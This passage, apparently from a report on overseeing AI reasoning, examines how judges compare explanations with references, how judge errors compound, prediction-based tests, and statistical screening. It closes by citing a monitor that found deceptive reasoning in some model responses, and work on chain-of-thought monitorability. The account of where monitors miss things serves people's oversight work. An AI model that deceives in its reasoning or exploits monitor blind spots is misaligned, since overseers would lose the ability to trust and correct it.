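Adding references helps an overseer accept valid reasoning that a single reference omits. Suppose an overseer uses the judge from the earlier example, accepts any explanation it matches to at least one of five references, and the judge's errors are independent. A valid explanation that follows one of the four new references but not the original will pass 88% of the time, up from 18%. But an explanation that differs from all five will pass 63% of the time, also up from 18%, because the judge has five chances to make a false match. Using more references therefore requires a stricter judge, as well as experts to write them.

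Narrower questions leave the judge less room to interpret. The judge in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* answers a fixed list of questions about each piece of reasoning, such as which algorithm it names and where it checks its result. The judge supplies exact quotations where it can and leaves an answer blank if it finds nothing relevant. After answering these questions, it decides whether the reasoning follows a particular reference strategy, and it may answer "partial". An overseer can confirm that each quotation exists with a text search, but this doesn't show that the judge understood it.

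Using narrow questions requires someone to write new ones for each kind of problem, and a consideration that nobody asked about can go unnoticed. Splitting one broad judgment into ten narrow ones also again lets errors accumulate. Narrow questions are worth using only if each is much easier to answer than the original.

### Using disagreement between judges

An overseer can report the range of results across several judges, as Young recommends for the planted-hint tests. This takes little more than extra computing. But a wide range doesn't show which judge is right, and judges with the same bias can produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

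Having people review the pairs on which judges disagree takes much more work. Three independent judges with the error rates in the earlier example would disagree on about 570 of the 1,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as a single judge would flag. People who read those pairs and the 44 that all three judges flagged would see almost every real difference, but they would have to read about 615 pairs to find 50. More accurate judges would disagree less often. Judges that shared more errors would also disagree less often, but more of their mistakes would go unnoticed because all three would make the same ones.

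People may not settle these cases either. The annotators who sorted reasoning into formal and everyday types disagreed partly because some texts showed signs of both. If people comparing explanations disagree for the same reason, one person's verdict would hide the ambiguity. An overseer should therefore have at least two people judge such a pair independently and record any disagreement.

### Testing what an explanation lets a reader predict

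Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. This needs no reference explanation, because evaluators can check the predictions against the model's later behaviour.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran such a test with 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. The test had four steps:

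1. A model answers the first question and explains its answer.
2. The same model answers the second question.
3. A judge sees both questions and the model's first answer, and predicts its second answer.
4. The judge predicts again after reading the explanation of the first answer.

The explanation's score is the increase in the share of predictions that exactly match the model's real second answer. Hong and Roth tested three small models with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and repeated the test on one of them, Llama-3-8B, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The table shows, for that model, the increase in percentage points and how often the two judges made exactly the same prediction after reading the explanation.

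| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, GPT-5-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Judges' predictions identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 17.9 | 53% |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 3.9 | 29% |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 36% |
| A justification written with the answer already given | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35% |
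| The influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The most influential word alone | −0.3 | −0.1 | 32% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both judges most. With GPT-5-mini, it corrected 332 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. Even with this kind of explanation, the two judges made identical predictions only 53% of the time, though this measure counts two wordings of the same answer as different. When Hong and Roth compared only whether each judge predicted an answer or predicted that the model would find the question unanswerable, the judges still agreed only 77% of the time.

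The gains measure more than how well an explanation describes the model. The judge's published prompt contains the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so an explanation can help just by repeating facts from the passage. Even randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy by about 4.5 points with GPT-5-mini. Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the judge used it to predict the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of its benefit was not specific to Llama.

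Some explanations with the same content also score very differently on the prediction test. Quoting the influential sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 16.9 points, while a fluent rewording of the influential evidence raised it by only 1.7. Someone comparing reasons might call those explanations equivalent. A prediction test can therefore usefully supplement a same-reasoning judgment but can't replace it.

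*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries of financial documents. A language model reads the original and the summary separately and estimates the chances that the outlook is good, neutral or bad. If the summary is good, the two sets of estimates should be nearly the same. This comparison detects omissions that change a decision, but not those that change only the reason for it. For example, a summary of a loan application that replaced the applicant's debts with their neighbourhood could still lead to the same rejection.

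Prediction tests also need suitable follow-up questions and access to the model. An overseer can easily ask a model another question about a passage, but creating a realistic variant of a long project or a rare emergency is harder. *Necessary or Sufficient?* addresses part of this problem by testing whether the features a model cites match how it decides, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know than whether two models cite the same features.

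### Averages and screening

A judge that is too unreliable to settle individual cases can still help an overseer decide what to read. In the example with 1,000 pairs, reading the 288 flagged pairs would uncover 41 of the 50 real differences, while reading 288 random pairs would uncover about 14. Only 1.3% of the cleared pairs differ, but the overseer should still read a sample of them because the judge may consistently miss one kind of difference.

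Averages can also be informative because an overseer can correct them for known errors. If a share r of pairs truly differ, this judge will flag a share

0.26 + 0.56r.

When the judge flags 28.8% of pairs, solving for r gives the correct share of differing pairs, 5%. But the correction is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 22% instead of 26%, the same result would mean that about 11% of pairs differed.

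Comparing two systems is safer, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels out. If the true share of differing pairs rose from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise from 28.8% to 31.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, an overseer would need about 4,200 pairs from each system, or about 430 with a perfect judge. Automatic judges make samples of that size practical. But the comparison works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, and they may differ if one system writes longer or less conventional explanations.

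According to AEI, OpenAI's monitor found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. Even though some individual verdicts are wrong, this is good evidence of an improvement if the monitor is equally accurate on both models. Similarly, both judges in Hong and Roth's study ranked step-by-step reasoning first by a wide margin, although they often disagreed about single predictions. Effect sizes were less dependable, since the gain from quoting a sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points when the judge changed.

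Stated reasoning can be useful for oversight without being completely faithful. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the AI evaluation group METR, argues that complete faithfulness is a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need. It suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a full account of its thinking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. If METR is right, comparing reasoning with a reference should be most informative on tasks too hard for a model to solve without writing out its steps.
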